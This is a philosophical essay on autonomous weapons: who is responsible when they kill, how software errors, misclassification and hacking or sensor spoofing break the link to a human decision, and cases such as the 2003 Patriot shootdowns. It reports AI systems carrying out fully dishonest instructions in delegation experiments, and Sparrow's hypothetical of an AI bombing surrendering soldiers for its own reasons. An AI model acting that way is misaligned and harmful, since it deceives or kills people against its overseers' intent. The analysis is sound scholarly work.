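If launching an autonomous weapon is the human decision to kill, the officer who launches it should have to answer for the people it kills. Defenders usually accept this and consider it a strength of their view. But critics can also use it to test the launch argument. If the weapon kills a farmer and it would plainly be unfair to hold the officer responsible, it is hard to maintain that he decided on the farmer's death. Finding the officer responsible would prove less, since people can also be answerable for what they left undecided.

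Responsibility also comes in several forms. Someone who deserves *blame* has acted badly, and it may be fair to punish him. Someone who is *liable to pay* owes compensation whether or not he acted badly. For example, a father may owe his neighbour for a window his four-year-old broke, even if he was watching the child carefully. And someone may have only a *duty to explain*, like a surgeon who made no mistake but must still tell a family why the patient died.

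### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame is Sparrow's, from 2007. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. Its sensors work and its orders have not been mixed up. The AI bombs the soldiers for a reason, perhaps that prisoners would be a burden to guard. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

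It would be fair to charge the programmers only if they were negligent. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and the army then takes responsibility for that risk by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can do things its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

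The commander seems a better candidate, because he accepted the risk when he sent the aircraft out. Sparrow agrees that we hold commanders responsible on these grounds when long-range artillery shells land off target, and he allows that the comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because its orders influence but do not determine what it does. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the more we would be punishing the commander for choices he did not control.

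Sparrow argues that we can hold the machine itself responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. The suffering must also be such that we would feel we had done a serious wrong if the machine turned out to be innocent. No foreseeable weapon can suffer like that. If one could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put a different person in danger.

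The argument assumes that we can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if he could control and foresee it. Its other main premise is that an army may not use a weapon unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow defends this as the least respect we owe an enemy, since otherwise we treat him like vermin. The dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what his reasons were, and prosecutors can't enforce the rules of war with nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

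The argument requires a machine independent enough to take the blame away from people, but not independent enough to bear it. Robillard denies that anything could fit that description. Sparrow offers the example of child soldiers, who make their own decisions and aren't fully under their commanders' control, yet are too young to be fully responsible. The example does show that such agents exist. But few people would excuse a commander who had armed ten-year-olds just because he couldn't control them. We would blame him in large part for sending out fighters he couldn't control.

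Sparrow also concedes that existing autonomous weapons are much like other long-range weapons that can go astray. So on his account, the officer who launches a Harpy can be held responsible in the ordinary way, and a responsibility gap arises only as weapons become more independent.

### Taking a risk knowingly

The most common reply is that an officer can be to blame for a death he could not foresee if he knew the risk and took it anyway. In a version of this reply, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that if politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they knew or should have known would behave unpredictably, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. His example is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and destroys it when no human controller can step in.

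Suppose each engagement has a 1% chance of being a mistaken attack, independently of the others, and a commander authorises launches that lead to 200 engagements. He should expect about two mistaken attacks, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. He can't predict who will die, but he can be fairly sure that someone will. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit either, but few people would think this excuses him. So if Sparrow's foresight condition requires predicting the particular death, it is too strict.

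However, an ambulance driver also knows that ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians. If she drives carefully to an emergency and hits a man who steps out from behind a van, we don't blame her, because unlike the drunk driver she had a very good reason to take the risk. In the same way, Miller's reply lets us blame the commander for the two mistaken attacks if the risk of launching was unjustified. If it was justified, he isn't to blame for them, although he expected them. He may still owe the families an explanation, and his government may owe them money.

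This makes it difficult to speak of responsibility for *each* death. Two officers might launch the same weapon over similar valleys, with the same care and for the same reasons. The first officer's weapon kills a farmer, and the second's kills nobody. The first officer will probably feel terrible, and he should. But he acted no worse than his colleague, so if blame depends on how someone acted, they deserve equal blame.

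Wood (2026) argues that a person can control a system beforehand, by limiting where and against what it operates, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. His example is a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, which harms a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood says that the owner controlled the thermostat all along and failed in his obligations by not thinking of his colleague. A weapon can likewise be "will-extending" if its user sets the limits that make it serve his purposes, and he then stays responsible for what it does.

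The example works because the owner knew about the visit. If the colleague had dropped in unannounced, the owner would have had just as much control over the thermostat but would have done nothing wrong. An officer who sets limits before a launch can therefore be blamed only for what he should have considered when he set them. Wood also assumes that those who develop and deploy the weapons act in good faith, so his argument is about what careful users can achieve, not how careful armies will be.

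### The commander of a dangerous soldier

Military law already holds some people responsible for killings that others committed. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if he had effective control over his subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that this doctrine and the moral idea of shared responsibility are enough to determine who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully.

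Schieman's main case is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. With three others, Green took part in the planned rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and he shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted him on a special waiver despite his criminal record. At a mental health screening before the murders, he mentioned four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman holds that none of this reduces Green's blame, but that his superiors were also blameworthy for their negligence. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon despite good evidence that it can't tell fighters from civilians would be negligent in the same way. Schieman expects autonomous weapons to require more foresight and competence from commanders than older weapons did.

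This is convincing about careless commanders. But we blame Green's superiors for leaving him on duty, and nobody would say that they murdered the family. If a machine had done what Green did, nobody would bear the great majority of the blame, and the superiors would be no more to blame than they are now. Schieman can reply that the machine is a tool, and that we don't blame a rifle when it goes off because nobody maintained it. That seems right for present weapons, but it means that the deaths would be the result of negligence rather than murder, and that nobody would be to blame if the commander was not negligent.

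The legal doctrine also fits badly, because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) points out that to convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors have to show intention, and that a machine has none. A court would probably have to treat the officer as the user of a weapon and ask whether he used it recklessly.

### Blame spread over many people

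The officer is rarely the only person who contributed to a death. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to determine who is responsible. Bogosian lists the people who might be. An operational commander could face punishment for authorising the weapon when it wasn't worth the risk, and a tactical commander for failing to protect people nearby. The maintenance crew may have missed a defect. The procurement team may have set the wrong requirements or never checked that the weapon met them, and the manufacturer may have delivered a system that does not perform as advertised.

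Punishing someone is fair only if that person did something wrong. Suppose a manufacturer truthfully reports that a weapon has a 2% error rate on desert roads. The procurement team accepts that rate after a proper review, and the maintenance crew keeps the sensors clean. The commander uses the weapon on a desert road, where it destroys a water truck of a type that nobody had tested. The driver dies, although everyone involved met a reasonable standard. Bogosian expects that the driver's family may feel little grievance because the death was simply a tragedy. He may be right, but many families would want to know who thought 2% was acceptable. Bogosian also remarks that a bureaucracy can always find a scapegoat. This is true but not very reassuring, because punishing a scapegoat is unfair.

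Miller treats the responsibility as collective, shared by the commander and the designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the risk. This is better than looking for a single culprit. But people share blame in this way only if they knew or should have known that the risk was unacceptable, so Miller's account doesn't help with the water truck case.

The law can make someone liable to pay without finding them at fault, so it could require compensation even for deaths no one can be blamed for. Davey reports that Volvo and other large carmakers intended to accept full responsibility for accidental harm caused by their self-driving cars. The philosopher Peter Asaro told Davey that there is no real equivalent in war. An army can sue the supplier of a defective weapon, but a victim it wrongly targeted has no real legal recourse. Governments could change this by compensating for every mistaken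 attack without requiring the victim's family to prove negligence, then recovering the money from the manufacturer if the weapon was defective.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard propose another way to close the responsibility gap. Since nobody can predict everything an autonomous weapon will do, they suggest that the people who design, build and deploy it could voluntarily accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever happens, including what they could not foresee. They call this a moral gambit. Nobody may order an officer to take it, and he must know enough about the weapon and the place where it will be used to understand what he is accepting. These conditions would avoid holding him responsible merely because of his rank.

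A person doesn't become blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame. If a woman looking after her neighbour's son promises to answer for anything that happens to him, and a roof tile then falls on him, she has a duty to explain and perhaps to pay, but her promise doesn't mean she acted badly. Similarly, an officer's accepting responsibility in advance can usefully make it clear who will face the family and who will compensate them, but it doesn't make a careful officer blameworthy for a death he had no way to prevent.

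Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons and conclude that the officer should not launch a lethal one. With a weapon meant to kill people, they argue, he would be gambling with other people's lives, and even combatants who have given up their right not to be killed can expect that the enemy will kill them on purpose and not as the result of a lost bet. A defender may object that artillery officers gamble with other people's lives all the time. The difference would have to be that the gunner is uncertain about where the shell will land, while the officer here is also uncertain about whom or what the weapon will attack.

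### How people behave when they delegate

One practical reason to hold people responsible is that it makes them careful. Asaro worries that autonomous weapons weaken this effect, because commanders feel less responsible for what a system does when it is less predictable. Some experimental evidence suggests that delegating to a machine changes how people behave, but it comes from games about money.

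In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. They ran 13 experiments, according to Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *How AI promotes fraud* (2025). In the first ones, participants saw dice rolls on a screen and earned more if higher numbers were reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had an AI do it and instructed it by writing rules, choosing its training data, or setting it a goal that determined how far to put profit ahead of honesty. About 5% were dishonest when they reported the numbers themselves, but dishonest behaviour rose to 88% among those who set the AI a goal, Scientific American reports. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, found the effect whether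 people chose to delegate or had to. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, adds that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

These experiments studied cheating, not killing. A participant who cheats gains a little money at no risk, while an officer who launches carelessly gains nothing obvious and may end his career. The finding is still relevant because people got the machine to cheat more often when they could do so without telling it to. A commander who writes a rule to fire on every vehicle leaving a village has to see what he is ordering. If he selects a high setting for "mission priority" and the software then does the same thing, he never explicitly ordered it. Whether officers would exploit that is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to design weapons so that users have to state what they want attacked.

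The public seems to care more about errors than about who answers for them. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), a survey experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, tested concerns about accidents, responsibility for bad outcomes, and the indignity of automated killing. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, people were averse to autonomous weapons at first, but quickly came to favour them when a scenario gave them a lower risk of misidentifying targets than human-operated systems. Mentioning command responsibility had little effect. Respondents may have already assumed that a commander would be responsible, or thought that blaming him afterwards would do the victims little good. We can't infer from either explanation whether the responsibility gap is real.

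It is harder to study whom people blame. In the three survey studies in *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle and colleagues asked people to judge an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot. Each had to choose between a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike. The studies compare a human and a machine in the same position at the moment of the strike, whereas the launch argument is about someone who made his decision hours earlier and never learned that there was a child. The choice of target may also affect people's judgments. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, experiments in this field rely mostly on American respondents and often use "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

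### Whether a gap would make the launch wrong

An officer who launches a weapon without knowing how it will behave, and with no pressing reason to take the risk, acts wrongly and is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. Now suppose he had good evidence about the weapon, good reasons for the mission and suitable limits on area and time, and it kills a farmer anyway. The farmer has been wronged and nobody is to blame, so the gap is real. But the officer acted well, and the same thing happens with artillery. If a village had to choose, it would hardly choose a weapon that would kill ten of its people, each through somebody's fault, over one that would kill two through nobody's fault, just because someone could then be punished.

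Such a gap is therefore a reason for better rules more than for a ban. An army can record what its weapons detected and why they fired, investigate every mistaken attack, name in advance the officer who must explain it, and compensate the families. If it declines to do any of this, it is at fault for declining, and an officer who knows that nobody will investigate the deaths has a good reason to refuse to launch. Investigations also make it harder to plead ignorance, because although the first attack on a water truck may have been nobody's fault, somebody should have known about the problem by the third.

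Showing that someone is responsible for each death would not show that the launch was permissible. Miller thinks there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility, but he would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, largely because he thinks only human beings can understand moral principles and act on them.

The result is awkward for the launch argument. An officer who launches with care is responsible for the launch and the risk he imposed. He owes an explanation for the farmer's death, and perhaps his government owes money. If he had decided to kill the farmer, he would owe much more. So either he did not decide on this death, or launching a weapon is deciding on a death only in a much weaker sense than aiming a rifle is.

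Even the duty to explain can be hard to meet. Sparrow holds that relatives are entitled to hear the reasons for a death as well as the name of the person responsible. If an officer orders a strike on a radar, he can tell the family that he wanted the enemy's radars destroyed and that their son was operating one. If he launches a drone that attacks men whose behaviour fits a learned pattern, he can tell them that their son matched the pattern, but he may not be able to say what the pattern was or why it marked him as a fighter. Better rules can settle who has to talk to the family, but they can't provide a reason for the death if nobody had one.

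## Software error and hacking

The launch argument treats whatever a weapon does after launch as the carrying out of one human decision. That is easiest to accept when the weapon works. The objection from software error and hacking has three steps:

1. A launch is the decision to kill someone only if his death follows from it in the way the person launching intended.
2. Software errors and outside interference can cause deaths that do not follow in that way.
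3. So the launch was not the decision to kill the people who die like this.

The objection covers only deaths caused by a failure. If a weapon destroys ninety-nine radars as planned and then hits a school bus, the objection applies only to the strike on the bus. To argue against launching the weapon at all, critics also need a premise about how often such failures happen, how bad they are, and whether anyone can find this out beforehand.

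### Causing a death without intending it that way

The first premise draws on the philosophy of action. In 1973 Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. The climber wanted this result, and his wanting it caused it. Yet it may be that he "never chose to loosen his hold", as Davidson writes in a passage quoted in *On deviant causal chains*.

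Philosophers call such a route from a wish to its fulfilment a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that an intended result has to come about in the right way, but thought it hopeless to spell out in general what that way is. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Geert Keil defends both claims.

Another of Keil's examples is closer to the case of an officer who launches a weapon, because the climber does not act at all. A poor shot fires at a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired on purpose and wanted his victim dead, but he did not kill him in the way he meant to. A crew would succeed by the same kind of luck if their loitering munition's engine failed and it fell on the radar it was searching for.

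Most failures kill someone the officer never wanted dead, so the result is clearly not what he intended. Davidson's examples matter because they show that a result can match an intention without being intentional. A faulty weapon that fired at random into a camp full of fighters would kill mostly fighters, but that wouldn't show that launching it was a decision to kill those particular men.

Keil doubts that anyone can have a "stoic" intention, such as an officer's resolve at launch to accept any death his weapon causes, however it comes about. Such an intention would blur the difference between what we do and what happens to us. That seems right here too. An officer can accept the risk that somebody will hijack his weapon without making the hijacker's killings his own decision.

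But the first premise can't require an exact match, because, as Keil points out, every course of events departs a little from our plans. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind, with a novice who shoots rashly and hopes to hit. On her account, control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what could affect it on the way. A gust that moves the arrow an inch doesn't make the hit an accident. It is harder to say how large a departure is too large for an autonomous weapon, and the answer depends on what went wrong.

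### Four kinds of failure

If an officer launches a weapon against mobile rocket launchers on a stretch of road, for one hour, and it kills a crane driver, this could have happened in at least four ways.

The specification may be wrong. The engineers told the software to attack any truck with a long object raised at an angle, and a crane fits that description. Every part of the system worked, so a better sensor would have made no difference. Of the four deaths, this one comes closest to being a human decision, because the weapon attacked what people had told it to attack. If the officer knew the rule and knew about the building site beside the road, he decided to attack cranes, even if he didn't think of them as cranes. If only the engineers knew the rule, he decided to attack rocket launchers, and the death reflects their choice of rule more than his decision.

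In a misclassification, the description is right but the software wrongly matches the crane to it, perhaps because of dust or a low sun. Keil mentions a related case, mistaking one person for another, in which no link in the causal chain fails and the fault lies in a false assumption. A hunter who shoots a hiker he took for a deer meant to shoot the thing in front of him. The officer had no such intention, because he never saw the crane. If he knew the error rate, he decided to accept a certain number of such mistakes, and the driver's death expresses that decision rather than a decision to kill the driver.

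Suppose instead that the timer meant to end the mission after an hour malfunctions, and the weapon hits the crane in the fourth hour. The officer's decision covered this road for only the first hour, so it did not cover this strike. He is like a man whose parked car rolls down a hill and hits someone. The man may be to blame if he neglected the brakes, but he did not drive into the victim.

The last kind of failure is outside interference, which can take two forms. In one, an enemy leaves the software alone and gives the weapon's sensors something misleading to detect. In an interview for Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks mentions the term "passive hacking" for this. His example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which the perception software in many self-driving cars will misclassify as a speed limit sign. If an enemy disguises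 a crane as a rocket launcher, the weapon correctly applies the officer's rule to a staged scene. The officer's decision still contributes to the death, but the enemy chose the victim.

Deception can also lead to a correct belief by luck. In one of Devitt's cases, an adversary tampers with a tank crew's data feed to show civilians in front of a building, and civilians happen to be there. The crew's belief is true and well supported, but they would have believed it even if the street had been empty. A weapon could correctly hold its fire for equally bad reasons, and the result would look like a success.

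In a hijacking, an outsider takes over and gives the orders. Philosophers call a chain of causes "heteromesial" when it runs from one person's intention through the intentional actions of another, as Buckareff explains in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In the best-known example, from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the movements the man intended. But because the neurophysiologist decides how the man's body moves, philosophers widely deny that the man is acting. By the same reasoning, if a hijacker used an officer's weapon to destroy the rocket launcher the officer was looking for, the attack would be the hijacker's.

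Someone who hires a killer has certainly decided on a killing, though this argument may seem to imply otherwise, because another person carries it out. Buckareff notes that philosophers disagree over whether another person's intervening action always undermines the first person's agency. The hired killer seems to differ from the hijacker because he acts at the client's request and would probably stop if the client called it off, while the hijacker has no interest in what the officer wants.

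The four can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially when the software has learned from examples. If the network mistakes a crane for a rocket launcher, the specification was arguably wrong if somebody mislabelled a few cranes that way in the training images, but the error was a misclassification if the labels were correct. The officer can't tell which it was, and the driver's family would have little reason to care.

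### Klincewicz's argument from complexity

The best-developed argument about hacking comes from Michał Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*. His target is a popular case for autonomous weapons, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes because they are exhausted, frightened or angry. A machine has no such feelings, and Arkin proposes to equip it with an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. Klincewicz grants that such obedience would be a compelling advantage, and argues as follows:

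1. To obey the laws of war, a weapon must work out which facts about its surroundings matter.
2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software contains more bugs than simple software.
4. Attackers can exploit bugs to make a system do something else.
5. So weapons that are able to obey the law will be especially easy to hijack.
6. Hijacked weapons would do more harm than the weapons' obedience prevents.
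7. So the argument from obedience fails.

The first step relies on the frame problem, which Klincewicz illustrates with a story by Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Engineers then build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing irrelevant facts, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot spends its time identifying everything that is irrelevant, with the same result. People can think about what matters and then stop, but it is very hard to program a computer to do the same. A weapon near a hospital would need this ability, and it would also have to represent the building as a hospital.

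Klincewicz worries more about people who look for bugs to exploit than about accidents. He expects engineers to remove most of the bugs that make weapons fire at the wrong moment, and he thinks rare accidents may be an acceptable risk. Attackers, however, could use well-known weaknesses such as the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside memory for and the excess can run as commands. He also argues that two requirements in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons conflict, because making weapons that rarely attack the wrong target makes them much harder to protect against tampering.

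The middle steps are plausible but weaker than they look. More bugs usually mean more weaknesses, but how much an attacker can do with a weakness depends on the system's design. Engineers can let the complex software propose a target while a short separate program, simple enough to check line by line, blocks the release of a weapon outside a fixed area or after a fixed time. An attacker who took over the complex software would still be confined to that area and time. Klincewicz answers proposals for better security by insisting that people can break into any computer system. Perhaps they can, but assessing the risk also requires estimating how often they will succeed and what resources they will need.

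His argument also does not apply to every autonomous weapon. A radar-hunting Harpy, for example, does not need to solve the frame problem. Learned networks, which he does not explicitly consider, may need less hand-written code than he expected, but they give attackers another way to carry out passive hacking, which does not require a bug in the ordinary sense.

The argument depends mostly on its sixth step, which Klincewicz admits in a note that he takes for granted. To support it, he would need to estimate how many people hijacked weapons would kill and how many people disobedient soldiers kill now. He has shown that obedience brings a new danger, but without those estimates he has not shown that the danger is greater than the benefit, so his conclusion that armies should never deploy such weapons does not follow.

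### Cutting the link

Klincewicz considers a more drastic remedy, in which builders could seal a weapon off from all communication to make it very difficult to hijack. He objects that such a weapon would be useful only where little changes, as in an open desert or at sea, and that removing people from the loop altogether would make it harder to hold anyone responsible. He also concedes that the weapon might still need satellite signals to determine its location.

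Sealing the weapon does not prevent passive hacking, because a weapon that selects targets has to sense its surroundings, and the enemy can alter them. Nobody can call a sealed weapon back when a ceasefire begins, either. But Danks warns in the Increment interview that if a weapon has an off button, the adversary will try very hard to push it. He would rather have a person make a well-informed choice about whether to proceed before the mission starts.

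That is sensible military advice, but morally an off button is much less dangerous than a full control link. If a weapon can receive only an order to stop, an enemy who learns to send that order can ruin the mission but can't make the weapon kill anyone. Commanders who refuse such a link for fear of losing missions put those missions ahead of the people a recall might save. Sometimes they are right to do so, for instance when the weapon is protecting a crowded ship.

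### Bogosian's reply about other weapons

Bogosian thinks that critics unfairly single out autonomous weapons over hacking. Fighter jets and power plants also contain electronics that hackers could attack. An intruder who changed the coordinates in a satellite-guided bomb could kill many civilians with equipment that armies already have. Remotely piloted drones are probably easier to hack than autonomous ones, he suggests, because they depend on a communication channel for their orders. Yet such attacks are rare, and armed forces have their own strong reasons to avoid weapons that an enemy could turn against them.

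Klincewicz's own evidence supports part of this reply. He reports that militants in Iraq regularly hacked Predator drones and recorded their camera feeds. Those drones had human pilots, so if the possibility of hacking were enough to rule out a weapon, it would rule out much of a modern air force. However, watching a video feed is very different from taking control of an aircraft.

But the comparison leaves out what an attacker gains by hijacking a weapon that can search for targets. He could send it after anyone who fits a description, without knowing where those people are, whereas a bomb with false coordinates destroys one place. A pilot may also notice when her drone stops responding and turns towards a town, and she can raise the alarm, but if a weapon is supposed to be out of contact for six hours, a hijacking might go unnoticed for that long.

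The point about incentives is only partly convincing. An army has a strong interest in keeping its weapons from attacking its own troops, but a weaker one in preventing an enemy from tricking them into attacking foreign villagers. The rarity of past attacks is also limited evidence, because enemies will try harder once an army relies on autonomous weapons. Bogosian does establish that the risk of hacking is a matter of degree, and that a fair judgement has to compare the autonomous weapon with the weapon the army would otherwise use.

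### Accurate software and rare targets

Even if software correctly recognises 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians, half the people it marks for attack could be civilians. In an area with 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants, the software would flag 99 of the combatants. It would also flag 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people. The table applies the same software to other areas with 10,000 people each.

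| Share of people who are combatants | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. It would seldom pick out the wrong person on a front line that civilians have fled, but it would mostly pick out the wrong people in a city with a few hidden fighters. To bring civilians down to 1% of the people flagged in the third row, it could flag only about 1 civilian in 10,000.

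Having the weapon check each person twice helps only if the second check might catch what the first one missed, for example because it uses a different sensor or views the person from another angle. If the two checks were independent, only about one of the 9,900 civilians would be misidentified both times. But the checks are not independent if the weapon just looks again a second later, because a man carrying a length of pipe will look much the same.

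The calculation assumes that the weapon checks everybody. If a commander sends it only to a building from which somebody has been firing, his judgement has already raised the share of combatants among the people it checks, so the people it attacks are more likely to be combatants. Enemy fighters who move among civilians lower the share of combatants. A commander therefore can't work out from an accuracy figure how many of the people his weapon attacks will be civilians without knowing where it will be used and who is there.

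### What a test can establish

One way to check that software flags so few civilians is to run trials and count the failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3,000. Engineers who run 3,000 trials and see no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, which the crowded city seemed to require, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

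Those numbers are large but achievable for image-recognition software. Making the trials representative is harder, as the classifier tested on desert roads showed. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, write that the performance of AI systems can drop rapidly outside the conditions of their training, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. They give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. Repeatedly tuning it to pass the European tests could make it worse in the tropics, and the opacity of the software makes such failures hard to detect.

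Danks similarly thinks that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in a particular context, but much less good at building systems that recognise when the context has changed. Substantial software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier trials, because the updated program is not the one that was tested, though engineers may be able to show that some parts still behave as before.

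No number of ordinary trials can measure the risk from an intelligent enemy. Ordinary faults occur at random, so their frequency in trials helps predict their frequency in use. But an enemy who discovers a weakness will exploit it whenever it suits him, so a weakness that never appeared in 3,000 trials could appear in every engagement on the same day. Teams that deliberately attack the weapon before the army buys it can find some of these weaknesses, but they can't give commanders a failure rate to use in their calculations.

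### Faults that many weapons share

Two groups of weapons can have the same average failure rate but differ in how likely they are to fail all at once. Consider 1,000 weapons, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten weapons will fail on an average day, and the chance that more than twenty fail on any given day is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose that all 1,000 run the same software, and that on 1 day in 100 some condition, such as an unusual kind of fog, makes them all fail. The average is still ten failures a day, but now there are no failures on most days and 1,000 on the day the condition occurs.

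An army that looks only at averages would be indifferent between a weapon that makes a few mistakes each month and one that rarely fails but makes the same total number of mistakes all at once. The difference matters to the people living under these weapons. A society can investigate ten mistaken attacks and compensate the victims, but a thousand at once could destroy a town or start a war. After two good months, the army might not know the danger existed. Soldiers can also share a fault, for example when a whole brigade receives the same false briefing, but some of them may notice that what they see doesn't fit it.

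Commanders can limit the damage by launching at most 50 weapons at a time and checking what each group did before launching the next. The fog can then cause at most 50 failures before someone finds out. They could also mix weapons with different software, provided the makers did not train them all on the same images. Launching in batches protects less well against enemies than against accidents, because a hacker who has found a shared weakness may wait to use it until the army launches all 1,000.

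### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had several causes. The aircraft's transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. Patriot's software used criteria for anti-radiation missiles that were too broad to be safe without a working transponder, and the rules of engagement were not strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

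The battery's newly trained operators launched the missile themselves after the system misclassified the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", but this seems to mean that it was working alone, because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the operators and concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

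A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, bringing the number of deaths to three. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that was mistakenly tracking him, but nobody was hurt. A later review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with apparently shooting down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of the eleven objects in that count were therefore friendly aircraft. This is probably due in part to the reason given in the table above, since friendly aircraft must have crossed Patriot's radars far more often than enemy missiles did.

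SpaceNews reports that the reviewers concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. They also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. The army already knew about these problems. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the reviewers called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and were puzzled that it had never received a robust fix.

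The Tornado case combines a specification that was too broad, a malfunction in another machine, and a misclassification. The operators decided to destroy an object on their screen that they mistook for a missile, and nobody decided to kill two British airmen. This is a problem for critics who think that a human decision on each target is enough to prevent such deaths. It is also a problem for defenders, because the system belonged to the most reassuring class of autonomous weapons, the ones that shoot at fast-moving objects in the sky.

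### Target recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence from the field is thin, and little of it concerns weapons that fire by themselves. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. It also cites a Ukrainian drone developer who says that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of its targets. Both figures are far below the 99% in the example.

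Neither figure measures how often such software marks something harmless as a target, though. That rate matters most here, and without it we can't tell how many civilians the software would attack. A drone that misses half the tanks it should hit is a poor weapon, but those misses harm no civilians. A low success rate might even reflect caution, since engineers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by having the software fire only when its score is very high.

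Livingstone writes mainly about a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. A Tomahawk cruise missile killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials she cites. A later UN mission counted 157 deaths. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation and had been inside the compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

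Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and AI's role is still unresolved. Minab is therefore not a known failure of an autonomous weapon. But if old information caused the error, better image recognition might not have prevented it. Software could have identified the building correctly and still sent the missile to a school, because the building's use had changed.

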